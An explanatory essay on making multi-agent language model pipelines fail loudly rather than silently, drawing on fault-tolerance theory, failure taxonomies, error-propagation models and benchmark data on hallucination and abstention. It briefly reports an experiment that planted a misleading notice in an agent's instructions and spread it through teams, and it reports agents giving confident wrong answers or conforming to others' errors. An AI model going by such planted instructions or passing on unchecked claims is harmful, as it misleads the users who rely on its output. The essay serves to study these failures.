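# Making multi-agent language model pipelines fail loudly instead of silently

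## Faults, errors and failures in a pipeline of agents

Fault-tolerant computing is the branch of engineering that keeps a system's results right, or at least harmless, when some of its parts go wrong. Engineers developed it for processors, networks and conventional programs. Multi-agent pipelines, in which several language models work in sequence, raise the same problem in a different form. An agent here is a language model that runs with a role, instructions and often tools, and whose output feeds other software or other agents. Each agent's step is a stage, and passing one stage's output to the next is a handoff.

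*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies a typical pipeline in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the problem after seeing that proposal, and a critic reviews the result. Most of what follows uses a simpler business example, in which a reader agent extracts figures from a company's documents, an analyst agent computes totals from those figures, and a writer agent drafts a report based on the totals.

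Suppose the reader copies a revenue figure from last year's column instead of this year's. The analyst adds up the figures correctly, and the writer turns the total into a clear paragraph. Every stage has finished its work, but the company has a polished report with a wrong number in it. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that arrives without any signal of the error. A loud failure produces a signal, so the system or a person can stop, retry or correct the work.

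### What ordinary error handling can see

Most software detects problems in a few standard ways. A program raises an exception when it cannot carry out an instruction, such as opening a file that does not exist. A timeout marks a step as failed if no reply arrives within a set period. Web services attach a status code to each reply, such as 200 for a successful request and 400 for a malformed one.

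These devices register whether an exchange took place, but not whether its content is true. When the reader copies the wrong column, the reply still comes back promptly with code 200 and no exception. A format check that confirms the reply has a number where the analyst needs one also misses the error, because last year's revenue is a number too. One practitioner who answered the survey in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) suggested separating syntactic failures from semantic ones, which is roughly this distinction between form and meaning.

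*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, classified about three quarters of the failures it recorded as semantic. Silent failures are also harder to diagnose because, as *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out, tools that trace a failure back to the responsible step need an observable failure to start from.

### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives "fault", "error" and "failure" the separate meanings that engineers now generally accept. A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until an input activates it, and an error can be latent, meaning present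 but undetected.

An error does not always become a failure. The wrong revenue figure does no harm if no total uses it, or if a second copy of the figure overrides it. But if a component's output contains the error, that component has failed, and its failure is a fault for whatever receives the output. This can happen at each step of a pipeline. When the reader passes the wrong figure to the analyst, the reader's failure is a fault for the analyst in this technical sense, even though the analyst did nothing wrong.

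*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a failure in a personal-assistant system. A nightly job used model calls to pick out signals from about 290 notes, and a further call to combine them. The job's logging function wrote diagnostic messages into the same channel as the results. This fault lay dormant until a malformed character in some scraped text broke a request, which came back with status code 400. The text of the error message went into the cache as if it were a finding. The combining model then received the cache and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". Ordinary error handling had worked, in that the request returned the correct status code, but the pipeline passed the error on as data.

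Under the definition, either the bad character or the logging function could be judged the fault that caused the failure. Wu argues for the logging function because there will always be another bad character. The choice is even harder when the mistake is a model's own. No line of code is broken when the reader copies the wrong column. The cause might be the layout of the table, the wording of the instructions or something in the model's training, and an investigator may never settle which. This is one reason to concentrate on errors and failures, which someone can at least observe by comparing the figure with the document.

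Avižienis and colleagues also define failure as a departure from what the system is meant to do, which may differ from its written specification. A report can therefore follow every instruction and still be a failure if the instructions left out something the user needed.

### The ladder of failure types

Engineers rank the ways a component can fail by how much trouble each causes for everything downstream. Krakowiak (2009), in *Middleware Architecture with Patterns and Frameworks*, ranks them from fail-stop through omission and timing failures to Byzantine failures. Course notes from UNSW distinguish a plain crash from fail-stop, in which clients can tell that the server has halted. St. Olaf College's course notes, *Fault tolerance*, add the "response failure", in which a server sends a wrong value.

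| Failure type | What the component does | What the next stage gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | Halts, in a way others can detect | No output, and a clear sign of trouble |
| Crash | Halts without notice | Nothing, which might also mean a slow reply |
| Omission | Skips some messages and otherwise works | An incomplete set of inputs |
| Timing | Delivers too early or too late | The right value at the wrong moment |
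| Response | Delivers a wrong value | A normal-looking input that is false |
| Byzantine | Behaves arbitrarily, and may send different values to different recipients | Anything at all |

Exceptions, timeouts and status codes handle the failures in the upper rows fairly well. A confidently wrong agent belongs in the row for response failures. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) sorts failures by time and by value. In that scheme, the agent's output arrives at the right time, but its value is wrong and nothing signals the error.

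The reader can also fail inconsistently without any malice. If the analyst and the writer ask it for the same figure in separate calls, the model may give them different numbers. Avižienis and colleagues use "Byzantine" for precisely this case, where different recipients hold conflicting versions of one fact. The report uses the wider definition in Schneider (1990), *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, which counts arbitrary behaviour of any kind as a Byzantine fault and so also covers a plain wrong answer.

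The word "silent" can be confusing, because in the older literature a "silent" failure is one where the component sends nothing. Avižienis and colleagues call a wrong result without a warning an "unsignaled failure".

The number of copies a service needs depends on the type of failure its designer assumes. Schneider shows that a service which must survive *t* failed copies needs *t* + 1 copies if they are fail-stop, since any output that appears is correct, and at least 2*t* + 1 if they are Byzantine, so that the correct copies still form a majority. Powell points out that a milder assumption makes the problem easier to solve but is also less likely to be true, and that the probability of its being true limits how dependable the system can be shown to be. An agent that wrongly hands over last year's revenue has broken the fail-stop assumption, so any guarantee that rests on it no longer holds.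 Assuming the worst is not automatically safer, though. Avižienis and colleagues note that the extra copies and more complex machinery can themselves lower overall dependability.

### Fifty-nine wrong reports in a thousand

Let each of the three agents err on 2% of its jobs, independently of the others, and let no later stage undo an error. A report is right only if all three agents get it right, which has probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.941. The chance of a wrong report is

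1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059,

or about 59 in every 1,000. The reader spoils 20, the analyst spoils about 20 of the 980 that remain, and the writer about 19 of the 960 after that. With no checks on content, all 59 are silent. Ten such stages in a row would spoil about 183.

The numbers here, including the 2% error rate, are illustrative. In Barrak's tests, the planner's error rate ranged from 0.79% to 40.49%, depending on the model and the benchmark. The number of wrong reports also depends on whether the agents' errors are independent. If all three agents failed on the same 20 jobs, only 20 reports would be wrong, but if no job caused more than one agent to fail, there would be 60. Overlap therefore reduces the number of wrong reports in a bare pipeline, but it becomes a problem when one agent has to check another.

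Later stages in some pipelines repair earlier mistakes, so assuming that none do is too pessimistic. Barrak found that an executor or critic corrected a wrong answer from the stage before 1.27% to 10.01% of the time, depending on model and role, and spoiled a right one 0.25% to 1.90% of the time. These percentages appear to be shares of all the questions an agent handled, since they then work out to whole numbers of questions. If so, the share of wrong answers that got repaired must be higher, perhaps much higher. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well repair more.

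However, Barrak's executor and critic saw the original question and could work through it from scratch. The analyst in the example sees only the reader's figures, not the document, so it has little basis for correcting them. Even if it corrected half of the reader's mistakes, about 49 reports in 1,000 would still be wrong.

### Detection, masking and recovery

A system can respond to an error in broadly three ways. *Detection* means noticing it. *Masking* means using enough redundancy to cancel its effect, for example by outvoting it, so that the output is still correct. *Recovery* means returning to a correct state afterwards.

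Krakowiak measures detection by coverage, the share of errors it finds, and latency, the delay before it finds them. Duplicating work and comparing the results takes many resources but has high coverage if the duplicates fail independently. Plausibility checks usually take fewer resources, but their coverage is often small because the limits have to be loose. A rule that this year's revenue must lie between half and double last year's will catch a misplaced decimal point but never the reader's mistake in the example, because last year's figure always passes.

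Masking lets work continue uninterrupted, but it can hide deterioration. If one of three readers becomes permanently faulty, the other two outvote it and nobody notices until a second one fails too. Avižienis and colleagues explain that practical systems generally combine masking with detection for this reason.

A system usually recovers by returning to a saved state known to be good and running again from there, but it can also reconstruct a correct state from the damaged one. In the example, the first method would rerun the reader on the original documents, and the second would correct the one figure and recompute the totals. Rerunning works for soft faults, which the same input does not reliably trigger. If the table's layout misleads the model every time, the second run will repeat the error, and the table has to be read in a different way.

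Stopping is easier than any of this, but a stopped system does no useful work. Gärtner (1999), in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, distinguishes *safety*, the property that a specified bad thing never happens, from *liveness*, the property that a good thing eventually does. At a road junction, safety means that no two lights show green at once, and liveness means that every waiting car eventually gets across. Lights stuck on red provide safety without liveness. Gärtner shows that detection alone can be enough for safety, while liveness also requires correction. A system that keeps its safety and gives up liveness is "fail-safe". The ground control system for the Ariane 5 rocket masked the failure of a single component but stopped in a safe state after two successive failures, because the cargo and the launch site were worth more than the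 launch.

Stopping a pipeline whenever a checker flags a result involves the same trade-off, and the checker will make two kinds of mistakes. A *false alarm* is a stop or warning on a correct result. A *missed error* is a wrong result that the checker lets through. Suppose a checker examines each of the 1,000 reports before delivery. The catch rates and false alarm rates below are invented, like the 2%.

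| Checker | Right reports delivered | Wrong reports delivered | Right reports stopped | Wrong reports stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 941 | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches 80% of wrong reports, stops 5% of right ones | 894 | 12 | 47 | 47 |
| Catches 95% of wrong reports, stops 20% of right ones | 753 | 3 | 188 | 56 |
| Stops everything | 0 | 0 | 941 | 59 |

The moderate checker removes four fifths of the silent failures, but half of its stops are false alarms because right reports far outnumber wrong ones. The strict checker catches 9 more wrong reports but also stops 141 more right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong report would do and who has to deal with the stopped ones. It could easily be worthwhile for a regulatory filing, but probably isn't for a weekly internal summary.

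Fault-tolerant computing offers four ideas for reducing the 59. Fail-stop design aims to make a component halt detectably instead of delivering a wrong output. Redundancy with voting gives several agents the same job and accepts the majority answer, which helps only to the extent that they do not all make the same mistake. Byzantine agreement protocols bring the correct participants to a single result even when others send false or conflicting messages. An end-to-end check tests the finished report against what the user needed, regardless of what the intermediate stages reported.

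## How wrong answers pass through pipelines unnoticed

The pipeline in the example had no checks on content, but most real systems have some, such as a critic agent or a final review. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong anyway, using 1,642 traces collected from seven multi-agent frameworks. A trace records one run, including the messages the agents sent each other.

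### Where checking breaks down

Cemri and colleagues read 150 of the traces closely and derived 14 types of failure, which they call the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Human annotators who independently applied these types reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. A language model did the labelling at scale, and its kappa against the human labels was 0.77, so the shares that follow contain some labelling error.

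Flaws in system design make up 44.2% of the failures, such as agents repeating a finished step or losing the conversation history. Another 32.3% come from misalignment between agents, for example when a conversation restarts for no good reason. The remaining 23.5% concern verification. In 9.1% of all failures the check was wrong, in 8.2% it was missing or incomplete, and in 6.2% the run ended too early. Faulty checks were at least as common as absent ones, so adding a reviewer at the end of a pipeline may not be enough to fix it.

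*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a typical case in which a sequential pipeline gave a confident probability estimate even though no later stage had checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. Each stage treated any input it received as good.

MAST sorts failures by what went wrong, not by whether anyone received a signal, so 23.5% is not the share of silent failures. An agent that repeats a step forever and one that loses half the conversation both count as design failures, but the first will probably hit a timeout, while the second may well finish with a wrong answer. The mix of failures also depends on the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, in which the agents share a workspace and an orchestrator, the component that directs them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that lost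 histories, conversation resets and repeated steps do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

### How many failures give a signal

*MAESTRO* counts silent and explicit failures. The suite contains 12 systems, but the failure figures come from three that solve the same set of tasks. Corrective RAG retrieves documents and grades them before it answers. Plan-and-Execute breaks a goal into steps and revises the plan as it goes, and Language Agent Tree Search explores several approaches. The researchers ran them on six small or mid-sized models, three from Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 series and three from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano). GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each answer was right and, if not, classified the failure.

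| What the system produced | Share of failures | How *MAESTRO* counts it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer with required content missing or too vague | 47.6% | Silent |
| A wrong fact or the wrong person, place or thing | 27.7% | Silent |
| An empty answer | 16.0% | Explicit |
| An exception | 6.4% | Explicit |
| No answer before the time limit | 1.9% | Explicit |
| Other | 0.5% | Explicit |

About 75% of the failed runs therefore failed silently and 25% explicitly. These shares depend on the definition of a silent failure, and there are reasons to either broaden or narrow it.

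The explicit share probably overstates how many failures a pipeline would detect. Exceptions and timeouts account for only about 8% of failures. An empty answer is obvious to a person reading it, but the next agent may simply continue without the missing text, much as the system in Wu's study continued with an error message. A test for empty output takes one line of code, but without it, around nine in ten failures give no signal that software would act on.

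A reader would notice some of the failures counted as silent. In one run, the system apologised and said its tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly. When the researchers had other models judge the same outputs, one classed this reply as an empty prediction, which counts as an explicit failure, and another classed it as a wrong fact, which counts as a silent one. The judges mostly agreed on whether a run had succeeded but much less on how it had failed, so the figure of three quarters is rough.

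The mix of loud and silent failures also varies by model. GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete, confident answers with the wrong facts in them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite more often returned nothing when it was uncertain, which is much easier to handle. *MASLab* (2025), a codebase that brings many multi-agent methods together, reports a case where most failures were loud. In AgentVerse, a framework in which a model first recruits a team of agents in a prescribed format, the open model Qwen-2.5-14B often got the format wrong and the system produced no final answer. These errors caused 53% of failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 57% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The researchers chose this combination because it was an outlier, but it suggests that the silent share may rise as models improve. A model that always follows the format no longer fails loudly in this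 common way, and its wrong answers look as well-formed as its right ones. Insecure code that passes its tests is similarly hard to tell from correct code.

A loud failure can be a false alarm caused by an agent other than the one that produced the answer. In several Plan-and-Execute runs, the executor found the correct answer, but the replanner kept rejecting it until time ran out, so the pipeline delivered nothing.

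### What later agents do with an earlier error

A wrong answer that comes with no warning can still be caught if a later agent redoes the work. Barrak measured how often that happens by comparing the answer at every stage with the known solution. The published repair and harm rates exactly fit one benchmark, AGIEval. Barrak ran its 263 exam questions through eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 2,104 runs. The rates are converted back into counts below, and the last count matches the final accuracies that Barrak reports separately.

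| Stage | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Left wrong | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 276 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 209 | 19 | 228 |

The executor corrected 27% of the wrong answers it received, and the critic, whose only job was to review, corrected the same share. The executor made a right answer wrong in 0.6% of cases and the critic in 1%. Together they removed a net two fifths or so of the planner's errors. But 228 runs still ended with a wrong answer, and in at least 198 of these the planner had made an error that neither later agent corrected.

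How often an executor repairs errors depends partly on how many it receives. In Barrak's table, Claude made repairs on 10.01% of questions, GPT-4o on 2.28% and Gemini on 1.27%, but Gemini usually followed a strong planner and had few errors to repair. If each planner model's number of errors was the same in every combination, Claude repaired about half of the wrong answers it received, Gemini about one in seven and GPT-4o about one in twelve.

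Barrak attributes large gains to a structured handoff, in which each agent passes on its result in a fixed, validated format. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming benchmark PythonIO rose from 61% in a simple pipeline to 98% in a structured one. The handoff can explain very little of this gain, because Claude was already right 96% of the time as planner in the structured pipelines, before any handoff. The same model working alone scored 54% on the same questions, so the prompt or the way the software read the answers must have differed between the two set-ups. On LogiQA, a logic benchmark, the structured format raised accuracy by about seven points in one combination and changed it by less than four in the other seven.

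The questions were multiple-choice, so an agent that doubted an answer had only a few others to pick from. Every agent also saw the question itself, unlike the analyst in the example, so 27% may be optimistic for a business pipeline.

### When an error grows

So far each answer has moved in one direction. In many systems agents also read each other's messages over several rounds, and an error can return to the agent that made it, now with apparent support from others. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt a model of epidemics to this situation. They follow a single false claim and ask, for each agent *i* and round *t*, how probable it is that the agent relies on the claim. Call this probability sᵢ(t). Three quantities determine how it changes:

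- The *adoption rate* β is the probability that an agent takes over the claim from one other agent whose message it reads and who already relies on it.
- The *drop rate* δ is the probability that an agent gives the claim up again in a given round, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.
- The *communication graph* records who reads whom. Its matrix A has the entry aᵢⱼ = 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*, and 0 otherwise.

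The update rule is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))].

The first term covers an agent that already relied on the claim and did not drop it, and the second covers an agent that did not rely on it before. The product is the probability that none of the agents this second agent reads passes the claim on, so the expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one does.

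While few agents have adopted the claim, the rule is nearly linear, and each round multiplies the error by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A). Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in absolute size, which measures how strongly the graph feeds messages back into itself. The error grows if this factor exceeds 1, that is, if

βρ(A) > δ.

If three agents all read each other, each one reads two others, and the spectral radius ρ(A) is 2. With an adoption rate β of 0.3 and a drop rate of 0.2, βρ(A) is 0.6, well above the drop rate, and the growth factor is 1.4. If every agent starts with a 1% chance of relying on the false claim, the chance is about 1.4% after one round and 2% after two. Growth slows as fewer agents are left to adopt the claim, and the probability levels off near 63%. The error would die out only if the drop rate were above 0.6. At 0.7, it would shrink by about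 a tenth per round.

Without the backward arrows, the analyst reads only the reader's output and the writer reads only the analyst's. No message returns to its sender, so the spectral radius is zero and the growth condition, βρ(A) > δ, fails for every adoption rate. That condition is for an error to sustain itself over many rounds. Errors still get through this ordinary pipeline because they only have to pass once from the first stage to the last. With an adoption rate of 0.92, the value Xie and colleagues fitted for a chain of five agents, an error by the reader would reach the writer with probability 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%. In Barrak's experiment, a wrong answer stayed wrong about 73% of the time at each handoff, so a little over half of the planner's errors survived both handoffs. For a one-way pipeline, these per-handoff rates are much more useful than the growth condition.

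The fitted values also call for caution, because Xie and colleagues obtained them by injecting a random codeword and counting an agent as "infected" when the codeword appeared in its output. This measures how readily agents copy text they have no reason to doubt, whereas a wrong revenue figure might contradict something else in the document. The fit also adjusts two parameters to an average curve with only four points to match, so a close match is not strong evidence for the model.

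In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data migration in the first agent's instructions and tested it in six frameworks. In five of them every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth, a chain, 89% did. Several of these teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance role, so reviewers do not reliably stop an error. However, the notice had an unusual advantage because agents tend to treat their instructions as authoritative. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom corrupted the final result in most settings.

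How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a supervisor and several workers, an error planted with the supervisor reached all agents. The same kind of error planted with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other, because it could spread only if the supervisor took it up. Checking the supervisor's messages would therefore protect more of the system than checking any single worker's. In groups that discuss as equals, no single agent controls what spreads, and agents may also give up a right answer to conform with the others.

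### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most quoted numbers on this subject: independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator holds the factor to 4.4. However, a team of independent agents does not give 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent.

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, across six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent team, agents work in parallel and an aggregator joins their outputs. In the centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results. In the decentralised team, agents debate with one another. The hybrid team combines an orchestrator with direct contact between agents.

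The study defines error amplification in two ways. The task-level factor, about 1.1 to 1.3, is the share of tasks the team fails divided by the share the single agent fails. The trace-level factor uses the tokens in the execution trace to estimate how much extra work arises when agents fail to coordinate. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are both trace-level factors, so they refer to extra work, not wrong answers.

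The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures. The third column below is calculated from the study's average success rates.

| Design | Success rate | Failed tasks relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor | Turns per task | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 | – |
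| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 | 515% |

The independent team did worse than the others, with about 18% more failures than a single agent. But its aggregator pasted the outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, so the result is not evidence against majority voting. The trace-level factor seems to explain little of the performance. In the regression Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations, its main effect was close to zero and not statistically significant once the model included the other coordination measures. The study also assigns each design a single value of the factor for all benchmarks, which makes the factor's effect hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the designs.

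The study's breakdown by error type gives better evidence that a coordinator catches errors. Agents left out information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, but in 8.3% under central coordination. Contradictions fell from a baseline of 12.3% to 18.7% down to 9.1%. The hybrid team, however, introduced coordination failures of its own in 12.4% of cases.

On average, these catches did not lead to more finished tasks, because the effect of teamwork varied widely between benchmarks. Central coordination raised success by a relative 81% on financial analysis, where agents could examine filings, news and operations in parallel. On PlanCraft, a Minecraft planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Splitting the task mostly created messages about steps that one agent could have taken directly.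 A pipeline whose stages depend strictly on each other is more like PlanCraft than the financial task.

Kim and colleagues also describe the overheads of 58% to 515% as token budgets 1.6 to 6.2 times as large as a single agent's, but the percentages match the rise in *turns*, meaning rounds of reasoning and response. The centralised team, for example, took 27.7 turns instead of 7.2, or 285% more. Turns vary in length, and they say they gave all designs the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. Even so, their figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that total token use rose, perhaps because of the messages between agents. By those figures, the independent team used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent, the decentralised and centralised teams about three times as many, and the hybrid team nearly five times as many.

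## Making an agent stop when it is wrong

A silent failure becomes a loud one if the component halts before anyone can use its wrong result. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) presents a method for designing fault-tolerant systems based on this idea. A fail-stop processor halts automatically after any internal failure, before the rest of the system can see the effects. Real machines can only approximate this, so Schlichting and Schneider aimed for processors that behave this way with high probability.

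### Two processors that must agree

Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), breaks the promise into three properties:

- *Halt on failure*: the processor halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see.
- *Failure status*: any other processor can detect that it has halted.
- *Stable storage*: part of its memory survives the failure intact, and other processors can read it and take over the work.

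Schneider approximates all three with ordinary processors that check each other. To survive *k* failures, *k* + 1 processors run the same program, while 2*k* + 1 storage processes, each on a different processor, keep copies of the stable storage. With *k* = 1, two processors run the program and three keep the copies. Whenever the program writes a result, the storage processes compare the write requests from the two processors. If the requests are identical, they accept the value. If the requests differ, or only one arrives, the storage processes signal both processors to halt and set a variable named "failed" to true. Any other processor can read that variable to check whether the pair has stopped.

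A disagreement does not show which processor is wrong, so the working one halts too and returns to service after passing a diagnostic test. Two copies are enough to detect an error, but masking it would take three. The storage processes detect and report the fault, so the faulty processor does not have to.

The guarantee holds only if correct processors produce identical requests and at least one of the *k* + 1 processors is correct. If both processors in a pair compute the same wrong value, their requests match and the error goes through. Schneider points out that no finite amount of hardware can rule this out, and concedes that the construction may be too expensive for all but the most demanding applications.

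### Why a language model does not stop by itself

By default, the reader agent in the example has none of the three properties. A language model continues whatever text it receives and does not check the result against an independent one. When the agent copies last year's revenue, it runs the same kind of computation as when it copies the right figure. It does not halt, and the analyst cannot tell from the output that anything is wrong. The wrong figure may also stay in the conversation history, where later stages treat it as part of the record.

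A designer could copy Schneider's construction by running the reader twice and halting if the results differ. The software should compare only the figures, because two correct runs may word their answers differently. If each run errs independently on 2% of jobs, exactly one run is wrong on about 39 jobs in 1,000, and all of these jobs stop. In half of them, the first run was right and the stop was unnecessary. Both runs are wrong on only 0.4 jobs in 1,000. But if both runs misread a confusing table in the same way, they will agree on the wrong number, and independence is much harder to defend for two calls to one model than for two pieces of hardware. Other methods try to trigger a stop from a single run.

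### Assertions at the handoff

The most direct method is to make each stage produce a typed output, which is a record with named fields of fixed types, instead of a paragraph. Ordinary code then checks assertions, which are conditions that must hold before the next stage can start. The reader agent's record might contain the revenue, the year, the divisional figures and the passage that the revenue came from.

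| Assertion | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The revenue field contains a number | Prose or an empty field | Any wrong number |
| The year field matches the year requested | A figure from the wrong column, if the reader labels it correctly | The same figure with this year's label |
| The quoted passage is in the document and contains the figure | An invented figure | A real figure from the wrong column |
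| The divisions add up to the total | One misread figure | A whole column from the wrong year |
| The revenue differs from last year's, which the company has on file | Last year's total in place of this year's | Most other mistakes |

The last assertion catches the reader's mistake almost every time and would rarely raise a false alarm, since few companies report exactly the same revenue twice. However, somebody has to think of the mistake before writing the test. Wu reviewed 15 silent incidents in the personal-assistant system to see whether the checks already in place could have caught them. They would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks did not cover that kind of problem. After the repairs, the new checks at least partly blocked a repeat in 13 cases. Assertions are therefore much better at keeping old errors from returning than at catching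 new ones.

Software can also introduce errors when it reads a model's output. One program in Wu's system expected three lines for each item and identified the fields by their position. When the model left out a line, every later field moved up by one, and users received messages with a separator string where the title should have been. If the fields had been named, the program would have detected the missing one and could have stopped.

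Checks can fail silently too. In the same system, 67 checks had their code in a field that the checking program did not read. For months, the program ran an empty instruction for each one and recorded a pass. Wu found the problem by deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which did not fire. A designer can run this kind of test with little effort by feeding last year's figure to the reader's assertions and confirming that the pipeline stops.

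### When a value is missing

Suppose the company has four divisions with revenues of 120, 80, 60 and 40 million, and the reader cannot find the last figure. Many data tools skip blanks when they add or average. The analyst's code would then give a total of 260 million instead of 300 million, and an average of about 87 million instead of 75 million. Both results look reasonable, and neither shows that a division is missing.

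A safer design marks a result as missing whenever one of its inputs is missing. In floating-point arithmetic, for example, any sum that includes the special value "not a number" is also "not a number", so a missing input marked this way cannot disappear into a total. Language models follow no such rule, and an analyst agent that receives three figures and a blank may mention the gap, ignore it or fill it with a guess. The software should therefore hold back the call until the required field has a value. When several agents do the same job, discarding malformed answers before a vote serves a similar purpose.

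A fallback, a substitute step that runs when the main one fails, can keep an agent going when it should stop. The weekly review in Wu's system normally relied on a model call. When the call failed, a simple text filter took over and sent out leftover headings as the review, while the status file recorded that the model had done the work. The output was plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

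Sometimes the pipeline needs to block only part of the output. The writer could still report the three known divisions, mark the fourth as missing and leave out the total. The designer would have to specify in advance which results depend on which fields.

### Abstaining below a confidence threshold

An agent can also decline to answer when it is unsure. The designer attaches a confidence score to each answer and sets a threshold below which the job stops. The score might be a probability the model states or one computed from the probabilities it gave to its words. *Coverage* here means the share of jobs the agent answers, and the *error rate* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers the error rate if answers with higher scores are more likely to be right.

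The table shows how this might work if the reader does 1,000 jobs and gets 20 wrong. The distribution of scores is invented.

| Threshold | Jobs answered | Wrong answers among them | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 980 | 15 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 0.95 | 920 | 9 | 1.0% | 69 |
| 0.99 | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 184 |

The number of right answers withheld for each wrong one rises from 3 at the first threshold to 9 in the move to 0.95 and 23 in the move to 0.99. Four wrong answers still remain at 0.99 because the reader gave them high confidence scores. A table layout that the model consistently misreads could well produce such errors. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, withholding a fifth of the answers would leave the error rate at 2%.

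The best threshold depends on costs. Let *c* be the probability that an answer is right, *H* the harm from a wrong one and *S* the cost of stopping for a person to check. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − *c*)*H*, so it is worthwhile only if

*c* > 1 − *S*/*H*.

If a wrong figure is 50 times as bad as a manual check, the threshold is 0.98. This holds only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.98 are right 98% of the time.

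### How readily current models abstain

Models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge and does not penalise a model for declining to answer. It has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm defines a "hallucination rate" as

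wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the correct one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) gives rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

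Knowing more does not make a model abstain more readily. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark's results page, at 68%. Its net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up about 69% of the questions it did not answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. By the same arithmetic, Carbon, with a net score of 54, answered about 59% of questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

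Fable 5.1 and Carbon show this coverage trade-off. If partial answers count as abstentions, Fable 5.1 answered about 90% of the questions and was wrong on 24% of those, while Carbon answered about 63% and was wrong on 7%. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than roughly half as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong answer probably does that much harm in a pipeline where nobody checks the reader's figures.

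These rates don't predict how often the reader would copy a wrong figure, because the questions test recall and the reader has a document in front of it. They do suggest that a designer should measure abstention separately for every model and again after each upgrade, since changing the model can change how often an agent stops even if its instructions stay the same. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier set of questions. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon replaced Argon, the model with the 4% rate, in Google's Gemini app on 19 November.

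### Detectors trained on execution traces

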